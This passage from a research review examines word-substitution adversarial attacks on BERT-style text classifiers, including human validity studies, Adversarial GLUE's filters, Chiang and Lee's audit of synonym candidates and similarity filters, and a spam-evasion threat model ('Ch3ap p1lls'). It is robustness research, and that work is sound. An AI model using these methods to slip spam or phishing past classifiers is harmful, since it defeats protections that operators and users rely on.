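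Even then, three quarters of TextFooler's successes and 97% of BAE's would be invalid. This limit on the share of valid successes could be too low if texts with few changes have better substitutions than the rest, because a sample of substitutions overrepresents texts with many changes. It could also be too high, because two swaps that are each acceptable alone can distort a sentence together.

The cutoff is not especially strict as an average, since a 5 on the seven-point scale means "somewhat agree" and Morris and colleagues required an average of "agree". But with only five raters, one person can decide the outcome. Four answers of "agree" and one of "strongly disagree" average exactly 5, and the substitution fails. If a more lenient cutoff doubled TextFooler's share to 48%, texts with one, two and three changes would be valid 48%, 23% and 11% of the time. The estimate for lightly altered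 texts therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, but a text with ten changes would still be valid less than 0.1% of the time.

Sampling error matters less for the overall conclusion. With 100 rated substitutions per attack, for example, an observed share of 24% would be compatible with a true share of roughly 17% to 33%. Even at 33%, a TextFooler text with two changes would be valid only 11% of the time. Data of this kind can't reliably distinguish 96% from 99%, but the finding that most substitutions fail is much more secure. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports a lower figure, that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded because they do not preserve meaning.

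### Keeping the meaning of a word or the label of a text

A substitution can fail Hauser and colleagues' test without changing the correct label. Jin and colleagues had listed an unchanged human label and an unchanged meaning as separate requirements, and the word ratings address only the second. The difference between the two is especially large for news topics, because a report on a football match is still a sports report even if an attack garbles several of its verbs.

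Meng and Wattenhofer, two of Hauser's co-authors, had earlier tested whether people could still label texts correctly after an attack of their own. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), they found that crowd workers' accuracy in labeling IMDB reviews was only 2% lower on attacked texts than on the originals.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues report similar results for two of the four attacks. They attacked RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 170 IMDB reviews and asked people to rate the sentiment of the altered texts. After excluding texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, they found that people still saw the original sentiment in 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 82% of BAE's. In one review, TextFooler changed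 "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. Readers gave the altered review the most negative rating possible because the rest of it was clearly negative.

Hauser and colleagues' method would count that review as invalid, which is correct if the attack is supposed to swap synonyms. But someone who wants a hostile review to pass as a friendly one cares whether readers still find it hostile, and by that standard the attack worked. In a larger survey of sentiment texts, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that people gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's altered texts but only 55.4% of BAE's. Both figures are far above the word-by-word estimate of 1% to 4%.

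### A minimum word similarity for every attack

Hauser and colleagues also gave the other three attacks a rule that TextFooler already has, a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new word. Attack success on AG News fell sharply:

| Attack | Own constraints | With word cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% |
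| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% |

TextFooler succeeded on 84.99% of the same inputs with this rule in place. It has an advantage because it draws its candidates from the same vectors that the rule uses. BAE can only use words that BERT proposes, and few of these have a cosine above 0.5 and also keep the sentence similarity above 0.936.

A cosine of at least 0.5 is a weak guarantee of quality. All of TextFooler's substitutions meet this threshold, yet people accepted only 24% of them in context. The threshold may also reject some good WordNet synonyms whose vectors are far apart. The drop for PWWS therefore shows that most of its successes used substitutions with a cosine below 0.5, but not that all the lost successes were invalid.

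### Thresholds between the two extremes

Hauser and colleagues object that TFAdjusted's minimum cosine similarities, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, also rule out substitutions that people accept. They tried lower minimums. They also compared each altered text with the original instead of the previous version, so that small changes could no longer add up unnoticed.

| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | AG News: success rate | Yelp: success rate |
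|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against previous version (TextFooler) | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, against original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, against original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

Removing TextFooler's own sentence check raises attack success by only 3.8 percentage points on AG News and 0.9 on Yelp. When the check uses the same thresholds but takes the original text as its reference, success on AG News drops from 84.99% to 24.95%. The classifier's accuracy under attack rises from about 14% to 71%, with no change to the model or the published thresholds. Reporting only the threshold therefore omits the most important detail here, which is the text used as the reference.

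Attacks also succeeded more often under the looser limits than under TFAdjusted. On Yelp, TFAdjusted succeeded 5.3% of the time, compared with 11.09% and 25.18% in the last two rows. The comparison is rough, because Morris and colleagues used full-length reviews and added a grammar check. The table also gives only success rates, so determining how many of the additional successes are valid would require another round of ratings.

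### Whether BERT is robust

The paper concludes that BERT is "a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests", which is a weaker claim than its title makes. The evidence supports this conclusion, because if people reject three quarters or more of an attack's word substitutions, a success rate of 85% or 90% is a poor measure of how often BERT fails on texts with the same meaning.

BERT could have many valid adversarial examples even if few of TextFooler's are valid. TextFooler succeeds on 90.47% of the Yelp inputs it attacks, and an estimated 4% of those successes are valid, so it finds valid examples for about 3.6% of attacked inputs. That figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many inputs have a valid adversarial example. TextFooler's greedy search favors words that sharply lower the model's confidence, and a word that reverses the meaning should do that, so the search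 can choose a bad substitution when a slower search would have found a good one.

Hauser and colleagues attribute much of the attacks' success to feeding the model poor data, and their counts of word frequency support this for three of the four attacks. On AG News, the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements 18 times. For BAE the medians were 617 and 4. BERT-Attack is the exception, with medians of 585 and 344. The paper's defense builds on this explanation by training on randomly substituted words and averaging predictions over altered copies of the input. But a rare word can still be a correct synonym, and a classifier that fails on one because it has seldom seen the word has a real weakness, even if more varied training data would fix it.

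People who attacked a model by hand provide some evidence that better substitutions exist. Mozes and colleagues asked crowd workers to change single words in IMDB reviews until RoBERTa misclassified them, while preserving meaning and grammar. They succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews. Other readers saw the original sentiment in just 58% of those successes, so roughly 28% of all reviews had a successful attack that kept the label. These label-preserving attacks took an average of only 10.9 queries. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), found that people's replacements were significantly closer in meaning to the original words than those of every automated attack it compared except the genetic one. These results concern a different model and much longer texts than Hauser and colleagues used, so they aren't directly comparable to the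 3.6%, but they suggest that a low rate of valid automated attacks doesn't prove a model is safe.

"Robust" can also mean reliable in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for the model's mistakes. Yang et al. (2023), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe models like BERT as easy to fool with a few chosen substitutions but reliable under real-world noise. They propose measuring how common adversarial examples are among a text's possible alterations, as well as whether any exist. A model can still be vulnerable when these examples are rare, because an attacker needs only one.

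## Human studies of whole attacked texts

Ratings of single substitutions do not measure how readers understand the whole altered text. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed whole texts to 378 adults and asked which sentiment each text expressed and whether a person seemed to have written it. Some attacks did well on one question and badly on the other.

### Five criteria

The altered texts came from nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers for the IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes (MR) sentiment datasets. The attacks produced 25,283 successful examples, from which the researchers drew 3,168 texts of at most 50 words each.

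Validity is the share of readers' labels that match the dataset's label. The other four criteria concern naturalness, or whether the text seems to come from a person. Suspiciousness is the share of texts that readers think a computer altered, and detectability is the share of altered words they identify. Grammaticality covers the errors readers notice. For meaningfulness, readers give separate ratings from 1 to 4 for how clear the text is and how well it preserves the original meaning.

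Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text. They then tried to find the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

### Validity by attack

Readers gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

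| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
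| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |

For the top four attacks, the share of correct labels does not differ significantly from that for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, the share is little higher than the 50% expected from guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not break validity down by dataset.

The paper describes the remaining 28.14% as texts that readers would put in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

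The share of words changed had no significant effect on validity. But under Hauser and colleagues' stricter word-by-word formula, almost no text with ten changed words is valid.

### Suspicion and altered words

Readers judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered texts to be computer-altered. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 69% of the time, close to the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler's MR reviews. Readers were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of changed words, and the researchers deliberately selected texts across a range of shares up to 40%. An attack that usually changes fewer words would probably arouse less suspicion.

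According to the paper's introduction, readers also identified 52.38% of the altered words when they knew that the text was altered and exactly how many words to select. The paper's counts suggest that the attacks changed a little under a quarter of the words on average, so readers did roughly twice as well as random selection would have. When they were not told how many words to select, they found 45.28% of the altered words in texts they had already marked as suspicious.

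Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed the answers to their grammar question. They report, to their surprise, that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors, with suspicion rates of 44.6% for "yes" answers and 73.0% for "no" answers. But the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. If they reversed the answers, readers were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts. A reversal would also explain why BERT-Attack seems to have the fewest errors when readers see its texts alone but the most added errors when readers compare those texts with the originals. The paper's conclusion that grammar is not relevant to naturalness is therefore doubtful.

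Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found clearest.

BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than those of any other attack except FGA, but they often failed as attacks because readers saw a different sentiment in them. TextFooler usually preserved the label but aroused suspicion in 61.5% of cases. If a successful attack must both preserve the label and avoid suspicion, between 24.4% and 38.5% of TextFooler's texts qualify, depending on how many failed both conditions.

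### How Adversarial GLUE filtered its texts

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human judgment to build a test set. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks are sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and three kinds of inference between texts (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and a voting ensemble of RoBERTa models.

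The researchers first used automatic filters to remove altered texts that did not fool all three target models, including the two the attack had not used, and texts in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers, who had each labeled at least 85% of a practice batch correctly, then labeled each remaining text. The researchers kept a text only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

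For the word-level attacks on SST-2, the filters removed these shares of the successful texts:

| Attack | Did not fool the other models | Too many words changed | Rejected after human labeling | Kept | Test texts, all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 58.9% | 14.7% | 17.2% | 9.3% | 496 |
| TextFooler | 63.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 431 |
| TextBugger | 64.9% | 22.4% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 933 |
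| CompAttack | 53.6% | 19.9% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 362 |
| BERT-Attack | 66.9% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 324 |

SememePSO is the attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues call PSO. TextBugger introduces typos, and CompAttack combines typos with several kinds of word substitution. The full test set has 4,978 texts, including 672 from attacks that change sentence structure. Another 1,760 texts contain added distractions or come from people or hand-written templates, and these did not go through the filters.

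The breakdown does not support the abstract's claim that "around 90%" of the attacks' examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator, and many were rejected only because they did not fool a second and third model. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be a valid adversarial example for BERT. Annotators rejected between 53% (on SST-2) and 71% (on MNLI) of the word-level texts they saw.

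These lower figures also depend on the voting rule. Suppose each of five people gives the original label 71.86% of the time, as in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, and their answers are independent. Only 57% of texts would then get the original label from at least four people, so requiring four votes would raise the failure rate from 28% to 43% for the same texts. Wang and colleagues' annotators labeled 80.4% of unaltered MNLI examples correctly on average, and at that accuracy about a quarter of unaltered examples would also fail the four-vote rule, again assuming independent answers.

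### What each percentage counts

The failure rates differ partly because each one measures something different:

| Procedure | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, validity | A reader's label differs from the dataset's | 28.14% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, suspiciousness | A reader thinks a computer altered the text | 60.33% |
| Wang and colleagues, annotators only | Fewer than four of five people choose the original label | 53–71%, depending on the task |
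| Wang and colleagues, all filters | The text fails either automatic filter or the human vote | 90–95%, depending on the task |

Hauser and colleagues' word-by-word estimate of 96% to 99% is close to the 90% from Adversarial GLUE only by coincidence.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) used another rule to build a Tibetan benchmark in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*. Three people compared each altered text with the original and rated how acceptable it was, based on appearance and meaning. A text qualified only if all three rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Cao and colleagues repeat the 90% claim and say their own work led to the same conclusion, but they give no rejection rate. Their rule could reject a text just for looking different from the original, even if its label is obvious to everyone.

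### Embedding-trained models on the filtered texts

Adversarial GLUE was an early test of whether adversarial training in embedding space helps against attacks on actual text. Wang and colleagues tested RoBERTa trained with FreeLB and, separately, with SMART, which discourages the model's output from changing when its embeddings shift slightly. They conclude that both methods are "particularly helpful".

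The scores support this more for SMART than for FreeLB. RoBERTa's average rose from 50.21 to 53.71 with SMART but only to 50.47 with FreeLB. On the word-level attacks, FreeLB mostly lowered accuracy:

| Source of the texts | RoBERTa | With FreeLB | With SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.54% | 51.95% | 62.93% |
| TextBugger | 57.19% | 53.23% | 58.03% |
| BERT-Attack | 60.47% | 52.92% | 65.09% |
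| SememePSO | 49.81% | 51.15% | 62.65% |
| CompAttack | 55.92% | 52.18% | 61.37% |

SMART did not help every model. With BERT, it lowered the average score from 33.68 to 30.29.

This is a replay test, so a high score could mean only that the trained model makes different mistakes. The test is also biased against ordinary RoBERTa, because every word-level text had to fool RoBERTa models trained in the usual way. SMART's gain is therefore weaker evidence of robustness, and FreeLB did poorly despite the same advantage.

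### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

The strict human standards assume that an attacker needs the altered text to pass as ordinary writing. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this a necessary condition and explains that researchers measure it automatically because human judgment is slow and expensive. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so texts that contain them can hardly threaten a real system and are acceptable only as training material.

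In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers confuse security with other uses of adversarial examples, such as evaluation and data augmentation. They think security research should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want. They released Advbench, a collection of security datasets, and a simple attack based on heuristic rules, which they say has more practical value than earlier methods.

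Anyone can see that the spelling in "Ch3ap p1lls, 0rder t0day" has been altered, but the spam still works if it gets past the filter and a few recipients place an order. Of the four kinds of rule that Morris and colleagues describe, the spammer can ignore those about grammar, spelling distance and suspicion as long as the offer remains readable. The rule about meaning still applies, but only to the parts that matter to the sale, such as the product, the price and the link.

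The mail service may still restrict how many test messages the spammer can send, or it may correct spelling before classifying a message, in which case the attack also has to get past the spelling correction. The survey's point about grammar checkers is therefore about a particular defense, which an evaluator can test by attacking the whole system, including the checker.

Other attackers do need to avoid suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that awkward wording can give away a phishing email, and that a fake news story about "Donald Hobo" will not convince many readers. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because Dyrmishi and colleagues also accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker's goal and that human judgment matters less for systems that do not involve or affect people.

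Adversarial GLUE shows that a visible change can preserve a label better than a supposed synonym. On SST-2, annotators rejected 22% of the TextBugger texts they saw, compared with 63% of TextFooler's. Readers can usually still recognize "fo01ish" as "foolish", but a wrong synonym may change the sentence's meaning.

A low attack success rate under TFAdjusted's strict limits is therefore weak evidence that a spam filter is safe. A spammer can use every text those limits allow and many more, so the spammer's best attack lowers the filter's accuracy at least as much as the best attack within the limits.

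### Attacks written by people

Automatic attacks might produce bad texts because their word lists and similarity measures are poor. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* had 43 crowd workers attack RoBERTa by hand, which tests this explanation. The workers practiced first and saw the model's response after each attempt.

Participants fooled the model 86% of the time when they could choose any words, and 48.8% of the time when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in the field did even worse on this task.

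| Attack | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | All reviews with such a success (approx.) | Altered texts with more grammar errors | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% | 140,956 |

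The fourth column is the product of the second and third. It is approximate because Mozes and colleagues left out texts that readers rated as exactly neutral. The query counts cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

People can write valid adversarial examples, if valid means that the correct label stays the same. One worker changed "it boggles the mind" to "it amazes the mind" and "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest movies", which switched RoBERTa's prediction to positive. Readers still found the review clearly negative and rated it 4.3 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. But overall, people's successful attacks kept the original sentiment less often than the automatic ones and were not significantly more natural.

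The workers' low query count excludes the queries needed to highlight the words that mattered most to the model, which the interface showed them. Calculating these highlights takes about one extra query per word, or roughly 200 for an IMDB review of average length, so the real total is closer to BAE's 293 than the table shows.

TextFooler's results look much better here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, and the difference is even larger for BAE, which scored 55.4% there and 82% here. Text length probably explains part of the difference, because a full IMDB review gives readers many more unaltered clues to its sentiment than a text of at most 50 words.

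People also relied less on rare words, which Hauser and colleagues had blamed for much of the attacks' success. According to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, the words people removed in their successful attacks were typically about 1.6 times as common in the training data as their replacements, compared with about 12 times for TextFooler. Training a model on more rare words would therefore not necessarily protect it against the substitutions people choose.

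### Language models as judges

None of these studies tested a language model as a judge of validity, though one could do the job far more cheaply than a panel of readers. In a November 2025 version of their paper, Cao and colleagues still used three human annotators.

Scores on Adversarial GLUE suggest caution about using models as judges in place of people. At least four of five people chose the original label for every TextFooler text in the benchmark, but the best model that Wang and colleagues tested, a large version of ALBERT, predicted that label for only 66.71% of the texts. Used as a judge, it would have rejected about a third of the texts that people accepted. Current models are much stronger, but evaluators would still need to compare the models' judgments with human labels for each attack separately and include unaltered texts as a control.

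A judge that resembles the target model could make the same mistakes. If a substitution fools both, the judge will treat the correct label as changed and discard a valid adversarial example. The target would then appear more robust than it is.

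## What substitution sets contain and what the filters let through

Readers rejected many attacked texts, whether researchers asked them about labels, meaning or single words. Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the attacks' lists of candidate words and in the filters that should remove the bad ones. They used an existing collection of texts from successful attacks, mainly AG News items altered to fool a BERT classifier. They used no human raters and relied on the WordNet database to decide what counts as a synonym.

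### Synonyms of the wrong sense

A word with several senses has different synonyms for each. In the film review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for that sense. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, "recommend" means to push for something, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS, the attack that takes its candidates from WordNet, pools the synonyms of every sense, so it may turn the review into "I highly urge it".

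To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee used a program to pick the sense of each original word in its sentence and then looked up the replacement. PWWS had replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 texts. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to another sense. A further 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense or a noun made from a verb. (An appendix to the paper gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the first two shares, with 6.7% outside every category, and does not explain the difference.)

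One of these texts originally said that a scientist had analyzed a politician's blood, and PWWS changed this to "analyzed his lineage". In another, it changed the start of "A company founded by a chemistry researcher" to "amp company", presumably because "A" is also the abbreviation for ampere. PWWS has no meaning or grammar filter that could have stopped either swap.

These shares describe the words PWWS used in successful attacks. Its search prioritizes words that change the prediction, so the lists it chose from may have been somewhat better.

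### Candidates from word vectors and from BERT

The other three methods choose candidates without a dictionary. One takes a word's nearest neighbors among counter-fitted vectors, as TextFooler does. Masked-word prediction hides the word and has BERT fill the blank. Word reconstruction leaves the sentence intact and takes the words BERT ranks highest at that position, so the original word can influence the list. BERT-Attack and BAE each use one of the two BERT methods.

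Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates by each method for the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News texts. On average, the lists contained:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted neighbors | Masked-word prediction | Word reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, other sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
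| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 right-sense synonyms per word means that at least 78% of the words had none among their 30 nearest neighbors. For masked-word prediction, the figure is at least 92%.

One of the attacked headlines is "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The counter-fitted neighbors of "team" include "squad" but also "appliance" and "accoutrements". Masked-word prediction produces "helicopter" and "planet", which are plausible in a space story but do not mean "team". Reconstruction produces "crew" along with "ballot".

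Shorter lists would contain fewer bad candidates, but attacks that use them tend to succeed less often. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which introduced SememePSO, describes the same trade-off for limits on vector distance and on a language model's prediction score. Loosening these limits raises the success rate, but fewer of the altered texts are valid.

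### How good a standard WordNet is

Chiang and Lee require a valid swap to use, at minimum, a WordNet synonym. They acknowledge that a synonym of the right sense can still clash with the words around it, that WordNet contains a few mistakes, and that they did not ask people to rate the large "anything else" group. The program that picks the word's sense can also be wrong, which causes a good synonym to be counted as a bad one.

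The standard misses some replacements that work. For "sets" in the spaceflight headline, reconstruction produces "announces", which fits because the story is about a team that has just announced its launch date, but WordNet does not list "announce" as a synonym of "set".

Ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues suggest that many acceptable replacements are neither WordNet synonyms nor other forms of the original word. Their raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements in context. In Chiang and Lee's data, WordNet synonyms of any sense and other forms of the same word make up 9.1% of TextFooler's replacements on AG News. Even if people accepted all of those, more than half of the acceptable replacements would have to come from "anything else". For PWWS, the WordNet standard seems too generous, since 20.2% of its replacements had the right sense but raters accepted only 13%. The two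 studies used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but they even rank the attacks differently, with PWWS far ahead of TextFooler by WordNet's standard and behind it in the raters' judgments.

The audit therefore can't give the exact share of valid swaps, but it does show which kinds of words each filter removes.

### The word-similarity filter

By WordNet's standard, the words in TextFooler's finished attacks are no better than the candidates it started with, which suggests that its filters don't work well. Right-sense synonyms make up 0.7% of the counter-fitted candidates and 0.8% of the 49,510 words that TextFooler used against BERT, while "anything else" makes up 90.7% and 90.9%. However, TextFooler actually considers 50 candidates per word, and its search favors damaging ones, so the filters may improve the selection somewhat before the search cancels out the improvement.

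Chiang and Lee tested how well thresholds on word similarity could separate right-sense synonyms from each of the other types of word. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the threshold accepts. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 if both groups are the same size.

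| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The near-perfect score for antonyms is what counter-fitting was designed to achieve. (Chiang and Lee had this result wrong in a pre-review version of the paper and corrected it before publication in July 2023.) Wrong-sense synonyms are much harder to remove because each word has only one vector. The cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in a film review as in travel advice, so a threshold must accept the swap in both or neither.

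A score below 0.5 means that a word's other forms tend to be closer to it than its right-sense synonyms are. Raising the threshold then removes "commend" before "recommends".

### The sentence-similarity filter

The sentence filter at least takes context into account. To test it, Chiang and Lee replaced words at one to ten of the positions where TextFooler had changed a text, using one type of replacement at a time. They then used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare the altered text with the original in a 15-word window around the latest change.

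Antonyms lowered the cosine similarity about as much as synonyms did, and synonyms for the wrong sense of a word scored as high as synonyms for the right one. Other forms of the same word scored highest. Even random common words mostly kept the similarity above about 0.80. BERT-Attack and CLARE set their minimum at 0.7 or lower, so their filters would usually let random words through. Other attacks use stricter thresholds, but the scores for good and bad replacements overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them.

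In an example from Herel and colleagues, the encoder assigns a cosine similarity of 0.90 to "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad", and 0.89 when "tasty" replaces "good" instead. TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 accepts both changes and TFAdjusted's 0.98 rejects both, while a threshold between the two scores would accept only "bad". Herel and colleagues attribute this to training that relies on predicting the surrounding text, which also gives opposites similar representations in ordinary word vectors. Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders never learn to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which would also explain the high scores for random words.

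An attack that uses both filters has some protection against antonyms because the word filter catches them. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE have no word filter, and BERT does propose antonyms.

The sentence filter still removes some bad candidates. In one review, TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on, but with "mise" when Jin and colleagues turned it off. Without the filter, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, so the filter was stopping some attacks, though not many. The average similarity of the altered texts also fell, but Jin and colleagues measured it with the encoder the filter uses.

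*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* is more favorable to the Universal Sentence Encoder, calling it an effective constraint. The paper found that antonym swaps that keep the similarity high are typically less common than altered texts that fool a classifier. Both findings can be correct, because an encoder may fail less often than a classifier and still be unable to tell a good replacement from a bad one.

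### The part-of-speech filter

TextFooler's part-of-speech check blocks many swaps that would make the sentence ungrammatical, such as replacing an adjective with a verb. It can't detect a change of meaning when both words are the same part of speech, as with "good" and "bad" or "recommend" and "urge".

Broad labels such as "verb" also don't distinguish word endings. Jin and colleagues list "One man testify the ransom money to the other" among TextFooler's mistakes. The original verb was "shows", so the replacement has the right part of speech but the wrong sense and ending. Labels that distinguish singular from plural nouns and "show" from "shows" would catch the ending error.

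The filter also lets nouns replace verbs and verbs replace nouns in both TextFooler and TFAdjusted, according to Chiang and Lee's catalog of attacks. In another mistake on Jin and colleagues' list, "A man with headphones is motorcycle", the noun "motorcycle" replaces "biking". They attribute the error to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

Replacing one word can also change how a program labels the words around it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) analyzed 6,503 successful attacks and found extreme cases in which one new word changed the labels of five or eight tokens. A filter that checks only the replaced word misses these changes. They could mean that the sentence has become ungrammatical, or only that an unusual word caused the program to make labeling errors.

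It is unclear how much the part-of-speech filter lowers attack success. Jin et al. and Morris et al. both tested their attacks with individual components removed, but neither removed this filter.

### The grammar checker

According to Morris and colleagues, LanguageTool, the grammar checker in TFAdjusted, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model that detects commonly confused words.

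Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put their verbs in the wrong form. They removed the ending from third-person verbs, changed past-tense verbs to the "-ing" form and gave all other verbs a third-person ending. This made an average of 4.37 verbs per text wrong, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. It reported no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". News headlines leave out words, so a few of the changed verbs may have been acceptable by accident, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

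### How strict limits favor wrong word endings

Together, these weaknesses steer a strict attack toward other forms of the original word. Different forms of a word tend to have closer vectors than synonyms do, so a pair like "vote" and "voted" is more likely to pass a word threshold of 0.9. The swap also changes the sentence embedding less than a synonym would, so it is more likely to pass the sentence threshold. The part-of-speech filter allows a verb to replace a noun, and LanguageTool often misses a wrong verb form. In one of TFAdjusted's successful attacks, "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Vote" became "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted", and later in the text "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

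The counts for successful attacks on the BERT news classifier show how common this is:

| Type of replacement | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Fall in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 399 (0.8%) | 53 (4.3%) | 87% |
| Synonym, other sense | 1,632 (3.3%) | 118 (9.6%) | 93% |
| Other form of the same word | 2,471 (5.0%) | 530 (43.2%) | 79% |
| Anything else | 45,008 (90.9%) | 526 (42.9%) | 99% |

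The strict limits removed nearly all the words that WordNet does not connect to the original word. They also removed 87% of the right-sense synonyms, but a smaller share of the other forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee found a similar mix for three other classifiers, where these other forms made up 39% to 42% of TFAdjusted's replacements.

Whether "Recall Voted" is a valid adversarial example depends on the criterion. Readers can still tell what the story is about, so it keeps its label and probably its meaning, but it is ungrammatical. Such errors may partly explain why TFAdjusted's texts got better meaning ratings than TextFooler's, although those ratings were for reviews, not news.

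A classifier that changes its prediction because of a wrong word ending has a real weakness, since people often make such mistakes, but this is different from failing on synonyms. Suppose that training on shifted embeddings raises a news classifier's accuracy under TextFooler or TFAdjusted. Right-sense synonyms make up less than 5% of the replacements in either attack's successes, so the gain could come almost entirely from better handling of unrelated words or wrong endings. Showing that the model resists synonyms would require a separate score for attacks that use them. A defense that knows the attacker's candidate list in advance has the same problem, since most words on the list are not synonyms.

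### Better candidates and better filters

Chiang and Lee recommend that attacks using WordNet take synonyms only from the sense that fits the sentence. This would prevent "I highly urge it", but it requires a program that reliably identifies that sense. It would also rule out about four fifths of the replacements PWWS used, and it is unknown how often the attack would still succeed. They also recommend testing new candidate lists with human raters or controlled experiments, and testing filters on the odd sentences that attacks produce.

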